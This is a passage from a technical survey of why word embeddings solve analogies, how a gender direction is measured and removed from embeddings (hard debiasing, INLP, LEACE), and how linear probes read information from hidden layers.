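Arora and colleagues explain this with a model of how text is generated. A "discourse" vector for the current topic drifts in small random steps, and at each step the probability of a word is proportional to the exponential of its dot product with the discourse vector. They assume the word vectors are isotropic, meaning spread evenly in all directions. Averaging over all topics, they prove that the PMI of two words is approximately proportional to the dot product of their vectors, even when the vectors have few dimensions.

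They then treat the offset as the solution of a regression. For a relation whose ratios agree up to noise, each of the n words in the vocabulary supplies one equation for the d coordinates of the offset. Because there are far more equations than unknowns, most of the noise averages out, and the relative error is multiplied by about √(d/n). For their 68,430 words and 300-number vectors, that factor would be about 0.07. This would also explain why shorter vectors often do better on analogies than very long ones.

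The argument still assumes that the ratios agree, and other researchers dispute that the word vectors are evenly spread in all directions. Arora and colleagues tested their theory by computing the sum that normalises the word probabilities for 1,000 random discourse vectors. The sum stayed mostly within 10% of its mean, as the theory predicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues point to other experiments in which skip-gram vectors were not evenly spread.

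Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, do without isotropy. They say that a word paraphrases a set of words if it has the same distribution of context words as the places where all the words in the set occur together. For example, "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if its neighbours resemble the words found where "man" and "royal" both occur. For the royal analogy, the pair "man" and "queen" has to paraphrase the pair "woman" and "king". They prove that

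queen = king − man + woman + error,

with an explicit formula for the error. One part measures how far the paraphrase falls short. The rest measures the statistical dependence within each pair, and it cancels if "man" and "queen" depend on each other in the same way as "woman" and "king".

The identity holds for any four words, so its value depends on whether the errors are small for the analogies that people recognise. Allen and Hospedales assume, without proof, that word2vec's non-linear compression preserves sums of PMI rows well enough. A least-squares fit would preserve them exactly. They also assume enough text for every small set of words to occur together at least occasionally. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that the paper offers no systematic evidence that the paraphrases match real analogies.

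Their own theory assumes an exact factorisation and gives a condition that involves only the words in the analogy. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI, of two words as PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), and prove that the squared distance between the words' vectors falls linearly as csPMI rises. If two word pairs have the same offset, the distance between the words in each pair is the same, so the pairs must have the same csPMI. The proof also assumes that each word's context vector is a scaled copy of its word vector, and that every word has the same probability of occurring near itself.

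On Wikipedia, the correlation between squared distance and negative csPMI was about 0.5. Relations whose pairs varied more in csPMI tended to be harder to solve, with a correlation of −0.70 between variance and accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the method's tolerance of errors to frequency, because the factorisation is more accurate for words that often occur together. Accuracy was 95.4% for well-known countries and their capitals, which had a median of 3,436.5 joint occurrences, and 9.2% for countries and their currencies, which had a median of 19. But frequency doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy, since US cities and their states had the highest median, 4,483, and reached 74.4%, while superlatives reached 75.7% with a median of only 100.5.

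*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022), a thesis that builds on the paraphrase account, argues that csPMI has no evident meaning and that the assumption about context vectors fails on real text. If a context vector were a positive multiple of the word vector, a word's PMI with itself could never be negative, but for some words it is. The theorem's conditions also don't quite guarantee an analogy. They require the four words to lie in one plane and the opposite sides of their quadrilateral to be equally long, but a crossed quadrilateral can meet both requirements. For example, the steps from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and from (3, 1) to (4, 0) are equally long, and their starting points are as far apart as their end points, but the steps point in different directions.

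### Words as bundles of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the agreement of the ratios from a model in which each word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as male or female and royal or not. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest version, the chance rate of co-occurrence for two words is multiplied by 1 + s if they have the same value of attribute k and by 1 − s if they have different values, where s is the strength of that attribute.

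Suppose the strength is 0.5 for gender and 0.2 for royalty. "Man" then occurs near "king" at 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times the chance rate and near "queen" at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times, a ratio of 3. It occurs near another "man" at 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 times the chance rate and near "woman" at 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times, also a ratio of 3. The royalty factor cancels within each pair, so the two ratios are equal for every context word.

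The model also shows which dimensions carry the analogies. An eigenvector of a co-occurrence matrix is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The best least-squares compression of the matrix into K dimensions uses its K leading eigenvectors, those with the largest eigenvalues. Each supplies one coordinate of every word's embedding.

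Taking the logarithm turns the product over attributes into a sum. For d = 8 there are 256 possible words, but the PMI matrix has rank at most 9. In the simplest version, it has one constant eigenvector and one for each attribute, equal to +1 for words with the attribute and −1 for the rest (up to scale). Moving from "king" to "queen" changes only the gender coordinate, and so does moving from "man" to "woman".

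Without the logarithm, the matrix has additional eigenvectors for products of attributes. If male and royal count as +1 and their opposites as −1, their product is +1 for "king", −1 for "queen", −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". In this coordinate, the offset from "queen" to "king" is +2 but the offset from "woman" to "man" is −2, which makes the analogy less accurate. When the attributes have weak and similar strengths, these eigenvectors come after the attribute eigenvectors, and an embedding with few dimensions leaves them out. When the strengths vary widely, the two kinds are mixed in the ordering. On Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Korchinski and colleagues found that embeddings built from the logarithm solved more analogies than those built from the raw ratios. The accuracy of the logarithm embeddings also levelled off, rather than falling, as dimensions were added.

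The eigenvalues of the PMI matrix are also evidence against perfect isotropy. If the word vectors had no preferred direction, the main eigenvalues would be identical, but on real text they vary widely.

The model explains why analogies persist after the pairs that exemplify them are removed from the corpus, as Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos reported in 2020. An embedding can recover the offset from "king" to "queen" even if the two words never occur together, because in the model the gender coordinate depends on how each word co-occurs with the whole vocabulary. With d = 8, only 256 of the 65,536 entries in the matrix link two words that differ in gender alone. Deleting these entries changes the matrix by an amount that grows like the square root of 2^d, while the attribute eigenvalues grow like 2^d, so for large d the leading eigenvectors barely change.

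Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia by setting the co-occurrences of each relation's pairs to zero, and accuracy hardly fell. Their test is milder than removing sentences from the corpus, since it keeps each word's co-occurrences with the rest of the sentence. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with csPMI, which is undefined for words that never occur together. Accuracy on currencies may be low because there is little text about the rarer currencies in general, and the number of joint occurrences may only be a proxy for that.

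A larger version of the model, with d = 12 and added noise, used only a random 15% of the words, which removed more than 97% of the matrix. Analogies still worked well once the embedding had at least 12 dimensions. The model does not account for words with several meanings, such as "bank", or for attributes that form a hierarchy. It fits best where a relation changes only one attribute, which is more plausible for plurals than for synonyms. Fournier and colleagues found that offsets were far more regular for inflection than for word meaning.

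### Does the explanation carry over to language models?

A transformer language model computes a new vector for each word in each context, and no one has shown that it factorises a PMI matrix. However, its last step has a similar form. The model turns the preceding text x into a vector f(x) and has an output vector g(y) for each possible next token y (a word or part of a word). It makes the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), so the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "king" and "queen" is f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)).

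*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) builds on this with a model in which yes-or-no concepts lie behind both the text and the next token. For example, the text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. The paper first assumes that, in every text that leaves gender open, the model gives the same odds of male to female whatever the values of the other concepts. The vector for any such text then has the same dot product with every male–female offset, so the offsets are parallel, apart from components orthogonal to all of these text vectors. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues concede that it is too strict for real language.

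Their second argument concerns texts that determine the concept's value. After a text that calls for a female word, the probability of "king" relative to "queen" should approach zero, and so should that of "man" relative to "woman". Training therefore keeps pushing both offsets to separate the same two groups of texts. In such problems, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is known to converge to the separating direction with the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between the offsets tends to 1. On this account, the regularity comes partly from the training procedure and doesn't depend on the network's architecture. In simulations, linear representations emerged even when the dependencies between concepts were random, and some of the theory's predictions held in Llama-2.

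The proof holds the text vectors fixed and uses a simplified loss. It shows that the offsets point in the same direction, but an exact analogy also requires them to have equal lengths. It covers only the vectors in the final step, not the hidden layers.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined hidden layers, using 25 factual relations such as a country and its capital. For each relation, they approximated how the model gets from the subject's vector in a middle layer (France) to the final vector that yields the object (Paris). Their approximation multiplies the subject's vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, which is more general than an offset, where only the constant is added. They estimated the matrix from eight examples. To test it, they used it to edit a subject's vector and measured how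 often the model's answer changed to the one for a different subject. They call this rate causality.

They counted how often each subject and object occurred in the same training sequence. For two OLMo models, whose training data is public in its original order, they did this at eight stages of training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of joint occurrences, against 0.66 with the frequency of the subject and 0.59 with that of the object. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations with more than roughly 1,000 joint occurrences in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Once a relation had passed the threshold, the stage of training made little difference.

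Some relations were linear below the threshold, and three models are too few to show that larger ones need fewer examples. Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data, so frequency may not be the cause. Linearity also correlated with how well the models recalled the facts, and a frequent fact is easier to learn whether or not the model represents it linearly. Linearity correlated more strongly with how often two words occurred together than with how often each occurred, which suggests that the pairs themselves matter here, although the deletion tests suggested that they matter little for word vectors. A model may have to see "Paris" near "France" to learn a capital, whereas it can learn that "queen" is female from almost any sentence about a queen.

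## The gender direction and its removal

An analogy solver uses the offset from "man" to "woman" once and then discards it. In 2015 and 2016, researchers began to keep this offset as a vector for gender. They scored other words by how far their vectors extend along it, and removed it from the vectors of words that are not gendered by definition. Their results drew attention to stereotypes in word embeddings and started a dispute about whether removing a direction also removes the concept.

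### Schmidt's teaching reviews

The first work on the gender direction was a blog post, *Rejecting the gender binary* (Schmidt, 2015). Schmidt trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews from RateMyProfessors and subtracted the vector for "he" from the one for "she". Words on the female side of this difference included "ditzy" and "spunky", and words on the male side included "jerk".

Schmidt wanted to see how the reviews' language would look without the patterns that map onto gender. He removed every word vector's component along "he" minus "she", and then its component along "man" minus "woman". (These two differences are unlikely to be perpendicular, so the second subtraction probably puts back a little of what the first removed.) When words were ranked by their closeness to "she", "guy" rose from 1,826th place to about sixth. Words that had differed mainly in gender now lay close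 together, and Schmidt listed 377 pairs in which each word was the other's closest partner. They include "king" and "queen", but also "genius" and "goddess", and "surgeon" and "nurse".

Bolukbasi and colleagues published their paper nine months later. They credit Schmidt with identifying the bias independently and describe his approach as similar to theirs but simpler. They estimate one direction from several word pairs, compare it with human judgements, and do not remove it from words like "mother", whose meaning includes gender.

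### From ten word pairs to one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with word2vec vectors trained on Google News, which have 300 numbers per word, and kept 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases. A single pair is an unreliable guide to gender because a word like "man" can also mean humankind, serve as an exclamation, or be a verb, as in "man the station". They therefore chose ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

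Bolukbasi et al. (2016) tested each pair of gendered words, such as "she" and "he", against words that crowd workers had suggested. One list held 100 words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and another held 100 words with stereotyped associations, such as "sewing" and "football". They classified each word by which member of the pair it was closer to. Depending on the pair, this gave the expected gender for 75% to 93% of the words on the first list and 75% to 91% on the second. The pairs predicted stereotypes about as well as definitions, so a direction built from them probably mixed the two.

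The ten differences are not parallel, partly because each pair has its own associations and many words have a second meaning. For example, "grandfather" can be a verb, as in "grandfather a regulation," but "grandmother" is not used this way. Word counts from a finite text are also noisy.

To extract what the pairs share, Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They first centred each pair on its own midpoint, which leaves half the difference between the two words and the negative of that half. Centring the differences on their average instead would have removed the part they have in common. The first principal component is then the unit vector g that maximises the sum of the squared projections of the differences. For example, if three differences are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), their squared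 projections on (1, 0) add up to 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.28. Their squared lengths add up to 3, so this direction accounts for 76% of the total. No other direction accounts for more, so g = (1, 0).

For the ten real differences, each scaled to length one, the first component explained most of the variance, far more than any other. For ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, the variance explained fell much more gradually from one component to the next. A later thesis, *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020), also found roughly one important gender direction, and no significant difference between the remaining components and random ones.

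### Direct and indirect bias

With g in hand, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the direct bias of an embedding over a set N of words that should be neutral:

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c, summed over the words w in N.

The exponent c sets the strictness of the measure. With c = 0, any overlap with g counts fully, however small. With c = 1, the measure is the average absolute cosine with g. For 327 occupations it was 0.08, which Bolukbasi et al. took to confirm that many of these words have a substantial component along g. Vectors spread evenly in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05 with any fixed direction, so the occupations' average is less than twice the chance level, although some individual words have much larger cosines.

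Crowd workers' ratings are better evidence that the direction tracks stereotypes. Ten workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, male or neutral, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' projections on she − he. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were the most female occupations by projection, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" the most male. Projections from a GloVe embedding of web text correlated at 0.81 with those from Google News, so the pattern does not depend on one corpus or training method.

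Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated analogies without choosing the questions themselves. They took every pair of words x and y at most 1 apart and scored it by the cosine between she − he and x − y, as in Levy and Goldberg's PairDirection. For vectors of length one, this limit means an angle of at most 60 degrees. Without it, the best partner for most words would be "her", because "her" is so strongly female. Among the top 150 pairs, at least five of ten workers judged 72 to be gender-appropriate, such as queen–king. A majority judged 29 to reflect a stereotype, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon.

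Gender can also shape the similarity between two words that are both neutral by definition. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias. To estimate it, they wrote w⊥ for a word vector without its component along g and defined

β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w · v).

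The measure is the share of the similarity between two word vectors that disappears after projecting out gender and rescaling both vectors to length one. It was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball", but only 2% for "footballer" and "football", which are similar for an obvious reason other than gender. The measure assumes that the gender direction g captures all of gender, which later work disputed.

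### Neutralising and equalising

Removing the bias first requires deciding which words should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "brother" and picked out 218 gender-specific words by hand, treating doubtful cases as neutral. They then trained a linear classifier on these words to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries in the full embedding, and treated the rest as neutral. They acknowledge that the choice of gender-specific words is partly subjective.

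Their main method, hard debiasing, has two steps. Neutralising removes each neutral word's component along g and rescales the result to length one. Equalising takes a pair such as grandmother–grandfather and makes the two vectors identical except along g. The following example uses vectors with three coordinates, the first of which is the gender direction, so g = (1, 0, 0).

| | babysit | grandmother | grandfather | babysit · grandmother | babysit · grandfather |
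|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0.48, 0.8, 0.36) | (−0.48, 0.8, −0.36) | 0.90 | −0.13 |
| After neutralising | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.48, 0.8, 0.36) | (−0.48, 0.8, −0.36) | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| After equalising | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Neutralising "babysit" gives (0, 0.48, 0.64), and dividing by its length, 0.8, gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). The word is still much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words also differ in the third coordinate. Equalising replaces the parts of these two vectors outside the gender direction with their average, (0, 0.8, 0). To keep each vector at length one, it sets their gender coordinates to plus and minus √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. "Babysit" and every other neutral word are now equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather".

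The method centres the gender coordinates on their average before scaling them. In the Google News vectors, even "male" lies on the female side of the gender direction, so without centring, "male" and "female" would end up as the same vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that "male" lies on that side because of phrases like "male nurse".

Equalising also deletes useful differences, such as the verb sense that "grandfather" has and "grandmother" lacks. A softer variant applies a linear transformation fitted to preserve the dot products between all word vectors while shrinking the neutral words' components along g. This variant removed less of the bias.

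After hard debiasing, the share of the top 150 analogies that a majority of workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, while the number of appropriate ones stayed similar. The answer to "He is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on two tests of word similarity changed little (62.3 to 62.4 and 54.5 to 54.1), and accuracy on the MSR analogies stayed at 57.0. But the MSR questions test grammar, so they would reveal little of any damage to gendered meanings.

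The improvement on the generated analogies follows partly from the construction. Once she − he lies entirely along g, the difference between any two neutralised words has a cosine of exactly zero with it. Pairs like sewing–carpentry therefore score zero, and every pair on the new list must contain a word that was not neutralised. The most stereotyped pairs after debiasing, such as hostess–bartender and ballerina–dancer, do contain one. Bolukbasi and colleagues had no comparable measure for indirect bias because they lacked a ground truth. They report only that "receptionist" and "waitress" moved down the list of occupations closest to "softball", while "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved up.

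Mikolov and colleagues had already averaged offsets and Schmidt had subtracted them, and Bolukbasi and colleagues combined these operations into a general procedure. They estimated a concept's direction from several examples and tested the estimate against human judgement. The resulting vector gave every word a score, and subtracting it changed the embedding in a predictable way. The procedure is not specific to gender. Along the difference between the vectors for "minorities" and "whites", the occupations nearest to "whites" included "lawyer" and "legislator", and those nearest to "minorities" included "butler" and "footballer". *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) later described the underlying assumption as the linear bias subspace hypothesis, on which some linear subspace fully contains the gender information, and pointed out that the same idea applies to any concept.

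### Answers that the solver could not give

The paper's best-known example, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", came from 3CosAdd, not the paper's own analogy generator. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) reran such questions on the Google News vectors with and without the rule that an answer can't be a word from the question.

| Question | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
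|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

Most people would consider "doctor" the unbiased answer to the first two questions, but the standard code cannot return it. Nissim and colleagues argue that it is unfair to call an embedding biased for not giving an answer that the code excludes.

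The unrestricted answers do not show that the embedding is unbiased either. Linzen had found that 3CosAdd without the exclusion rule almost always returns a word from the question, whatever the relation. Nissim and colleagues saw accuracy on the Google set fall from 0.74 to 0.21 when they lifted the rule. A solver that answers "king" to "man is to king as woman is to what?" will also answer "doctor" to the question about doctors, whether or not the embedding is biased. The analogy is therefore a poor test of bias both with and without the exclusion rule.

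Bolukbasi and colleagues' generator leaves researchers less room to choose the question, but its output depends on its settings. For man–woman and "doctor", it gives "midwife" at the original settings, "gynecologist" if the vocabulary grows from 50,000 to 100,000 words, and "doctors" if the distance limit falls from 1 to 0.8. Nissim and colleagues also criticise selective reporting. In one paper, the researchers had accidentally reversed their question about race and still found an answer that seemed to confirm the bias they were looking for.

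None of this shows that embeddings are free of bias, and Nissim and colleagues insist that embeddings are biased. The objection also does not apply to the correlation of 0.51 between projections and crowd ratings, because that result does not involve an analogy solver.

### Recovering gender after debiasing

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argues that removing the gender direction does not remove the bias. The paper accepts that the direction is a good indicator of bias and that hard debiasing removes that direction perfectly from neutral words. Gonen and Goldberg tested two debiased embeddings, the hard-debiased one and GN-GloVe, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. GN-GloVe's training pushes gender information into the last coordinate of each vector, so that users can drop that coordinate.

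In the first test, they took the 500 most female and 500 most male words according to the original gender direction and clustered them with k-means, which groups points by distance without using labels. In the second, they trained a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which can learn a curved boundary, on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict the original bias of another 4,000. Random guessing would be right half the time. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had been male or female according to the original direction, and correlated this with the word's own original bias.

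| Test | Google News vectors, before | Hard-debiased | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". According to Gonen and Goldberg, this is because debiasing barely changes most distances between words. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since debiasing removes only the gender direction's contribution to the dot product of two words, which is the product of their cosines with g. For two words with cosines of 0.08, the average for occupations, that contribution is 0.0064, and even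 for cosines of 0.3 it is only 0.09.

Hard debiasing guarantees that a neutral word has no component along g and is equally close to both words of every equalised pair, but it doesn't constrain the distances between neutral words. Bolukbasi and colleagues had recognised this problem, which they called indirect bias, but, as Gonen and Goldberg note, they didn't measure how much of it remained or offer a remedy. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it.

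Gonen and Goldberg's tests do not separate gender from the topics that go with it. The labels come from the original gender direction, and the words at its extremes include "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other. A classifier could do well on such words by telling clothing and childcare from sport. This matters a great deal for locating the concept of gender, but less for the harm that worried Gonen and Goldberg, such as a program that screens job applications and learns from stereotyped words to prefer men, without access to anyone's gender.

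### Whether the subspace is linear

If gender information remains after one direction is subtracted, its representation might be curved, so that no flat subspace could contain it. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, observe that there is no prior reason to expect a complex social phenomenon to form a linear subspace, and that Bolukbasi and colleagues assumed gender does without testing it.

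Their test uses the standard non-linear extension of principal component analysis, since the original method is a form of that analysis. A function first maps each word vector into a space with many more dimensions, where the new coordinates can be, for example, products of the old ones. The method then finds the main component of the gender pairs in that space and subtracts it there. A flat subspace in the larger space can correspond to a curved surface in the original one. The method doesn't need to compute the new coordinates, because a kernel function gives the dot products between the mapped vectors directly. With a linear kernel, the procedure reduces to the original method.

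Vargas and Cotterell tried five non-linear kernels and combinations of them. They measured the association of male and female words with stereotyped ones, the bias of profession words, the indirect bias that Gonen and Goldberg had described, and the quality of word similarities. On every measure, the non-linear versions did about as well as the linear one. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias.

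The result shows only that these kernels gain nothing over a flat subspace when both start from the same kind of gender pairs. It does not show that the flat subspace contains all the gender information, since two methods can perform equally well while both leave most of it in place. Gonen and Goldberg had also cast doubt on the method that Vargas and Cotterell extended, so *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) looks for the concept's subspace in a different way.

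### One classifier after another

Gender may also occupy many linear directions besides g. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method for finding and removing them. INLP starts from labelled vectors instead of word pairs. It trains a linear classifier to predict the label and subtracts from every vector its component along the classifier's weight vector w, so the classifier gives every vector the same score. It then trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than chance. Each classifier is trained only on what the earlier projections left, so its direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

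Ravfogel and colleagues took 7,500 strongly male, 7,500 strongly female and 7,500 neutral words from a GloVe embedding, again labelled by their projection on he − she, and ran 35 rounds of the method. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The agreement between k-means clusters and gender, on a scale from 0% to 100%, fell from 100% to 0.31%. The correlation between the embedding's word similarities and human ratings in SimLex-999 rose from 0.373 to 0.489, so the projections did not damage the embedding by that measure.

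They also tested whether INLP worked better only because it removed more directions. A linear classifier predicted gender with 54.4% accuracy after ten rounds of INLP, and with 80.7% accuracy after they removed the ten directions defined by Bolukbasi and colleagues' hand-picked pairs. Removing the learned directions therefore eliminated much more of the linearly readable gender information than removing the hand-picked ones.

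INLP guarantees that the classifiers it has already trained can no longer predict gender. The stronger claim, that no other linear classifier can beat guessing, depends on the training data and on further classifiers failing to learn. Ravfogel and colleagues make no claim about non-linear classifiers. After INLP, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, although a support vector machine of the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance. Much of the bias among neighbours also survived. For professions, the correlation between bias among a word's neighbours and the word's original bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

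### Equal means and closed-form erasure

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the gender subspace consists of dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. Later work showed that one well-chosen projection is enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting gender, so the number of rounds INLP needs does not measure how many directions represent gender in an embedding.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) can need more than one step because a classifier's weights can point in a different direction from the difference between the groups' averages. Suppose the average vectors of the female and male words differ by δ = (2, 0). Within each group, the second coordinate tends to fall as the first rises. The best classifier uses this correlation, so its weights point along w = (0.6, 0.8). INLP removes the component of every vector along w. The difference between the averages becomes (2, 0)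 − 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96), which still has length 1.6, so a second classifier can tell the groups apart. Removing the component along δ instead makes the two averages equal in one step.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this second approach, mean projection, with 35 rounds of INLP. A single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less, but INLP scored better on a test of association between names and stereotyped words.

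*LEACE* (2023), named after its method of least-squares concept erasure, proved exactly when such a projection works. Under a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy normally used to train classifiers, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. The proof that equal averages are sufficient uses the fact that a convex loss averaged over a class is at least as large as the loss of the class's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction for the average vector, so if all classes share that vector, the predictor does no better than one that gives every input the same answer.

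Many transformations make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance. It centres the data and whitens them, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. It then finds the component related to the concept, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a yes-or-no concept it removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, and the formula reduces to

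r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · δ)] δ,

where μ is the average of all the vectors and w is δ multiplied by the inverse of their covariance matrix. The method reads the concept along w, as a classifier would, and subtracts it along δ. In the example above, a vector with x − μ = (2, −0.75) gives w · (x − μ) = 0.6, and w · δ = 1.2, so LEACE subtracts half of δ and leaves (1, −0.75). Mean projection would leave (0, −0.75). LEACE changes this vector less because its low second coordinate already explains part of its high first one.

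The guarantee does not extend to non-linear classifiers, which can exploit differences in spread or shape between groups with equal averages. For linear scores, it holds only under convex losses. Suppose a linear score is −1, −1 and 2 for three words in one group and 0 for all three words in the other. Both groups average zero, but assigning words that score below −0.5 to the first group and the rest to the second classifies five of the six correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other.

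A guarantee that holds for a whole dataset can also fail within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies in which gender can't be predicted overall but can still be predicted among the nurses. So when they applied INLP to 393,423 biographies labelled with 28 professions, they trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. They then measured the gap between men and women in how often their profession was correctly identified. With BERT vectors, the typical gap across professions fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

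## Linear probes on hidden layers

Before Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to remove a concept from vectors, other researchers had spent several years training classifiers to find out what vectors contain. A linear probe is a linear classifier that learns to predict a label from the activations of a frozen network, one whose own weights no longer change. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies of word embeddings, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) report that three groups independently extended it to the hidden layers of deep networks in 2016. Two of these groups worked on language and the third on images.

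### A classifier for every layer

The third group was Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate classifier on each layer of an image network to predict the same classes as the network itself. For a layer with the activation h, the probe computes

f(h) = softmax(W h + b).

The matrix W has one row of weights per class, so W h + b gives one score per class. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct class and leaves the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio compare the probes to thermometers at many points in the model. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so the probe can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Probes with several layers lose this property, and Alain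 and Bengio thought it premature to use them.

Each row of W is a vector in the layer's activation space, but a single row doesn't define a direction for its class. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every row leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the difference between the rows of two classes stays the same, and it is perpendicular to the boundary between those classes. Alain and Bengio used the probes to measure error rates and did not examine the rows.

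A probe's error reflects how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, not how much information the layer contains. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y reveal about each other. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Each layer computes its activation from earlier layers, so no layer can contain more information about whether a photograph shows a lion than the photograph itself. Yet linear classifiers generally do better on later layers. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion next to a hex dump, a printout of raw bytes. The dump contains more information, but a person could recognise the lion quickly only from the photograph.

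Their main example is ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes using 16 blocks of layers. The probe error on validation images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. It rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77 at the eighth block. The training objective applies only to the output, so nothing in the training required the classes to become more linearly separable in the intermediate layers.

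Part of this fall may come from the size of the probes' inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio reduced each layer to one number per channel (a channel is a feature map, or at the input a colour). The input has only three channels, so a probe there presumably had almost no information to use, while the number of channels grows from 256 in the first blocks to 2,048 in the last. But the error also fell between blocks with the same number of channels, for example from 0.77 to 0.51 over the six blocks with 1,024.

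A second experiment used a small network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Before training, when the weights were random, the probe error already fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The biggest improvement came at the first ReLU, a non-linear function. A random linear layer alone could not have helped, because successive weight matrices are equivalent to a single matrix, which a linear classifier could have learned directly. The ReLU gives the classifier new quantities to combine. A low probe error alone therefore doesn't show that training taught the network anything about the label, and researchers began to run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

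Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault. They built a needlessly deep network of 128 layers and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed half.

### Sentence vectors

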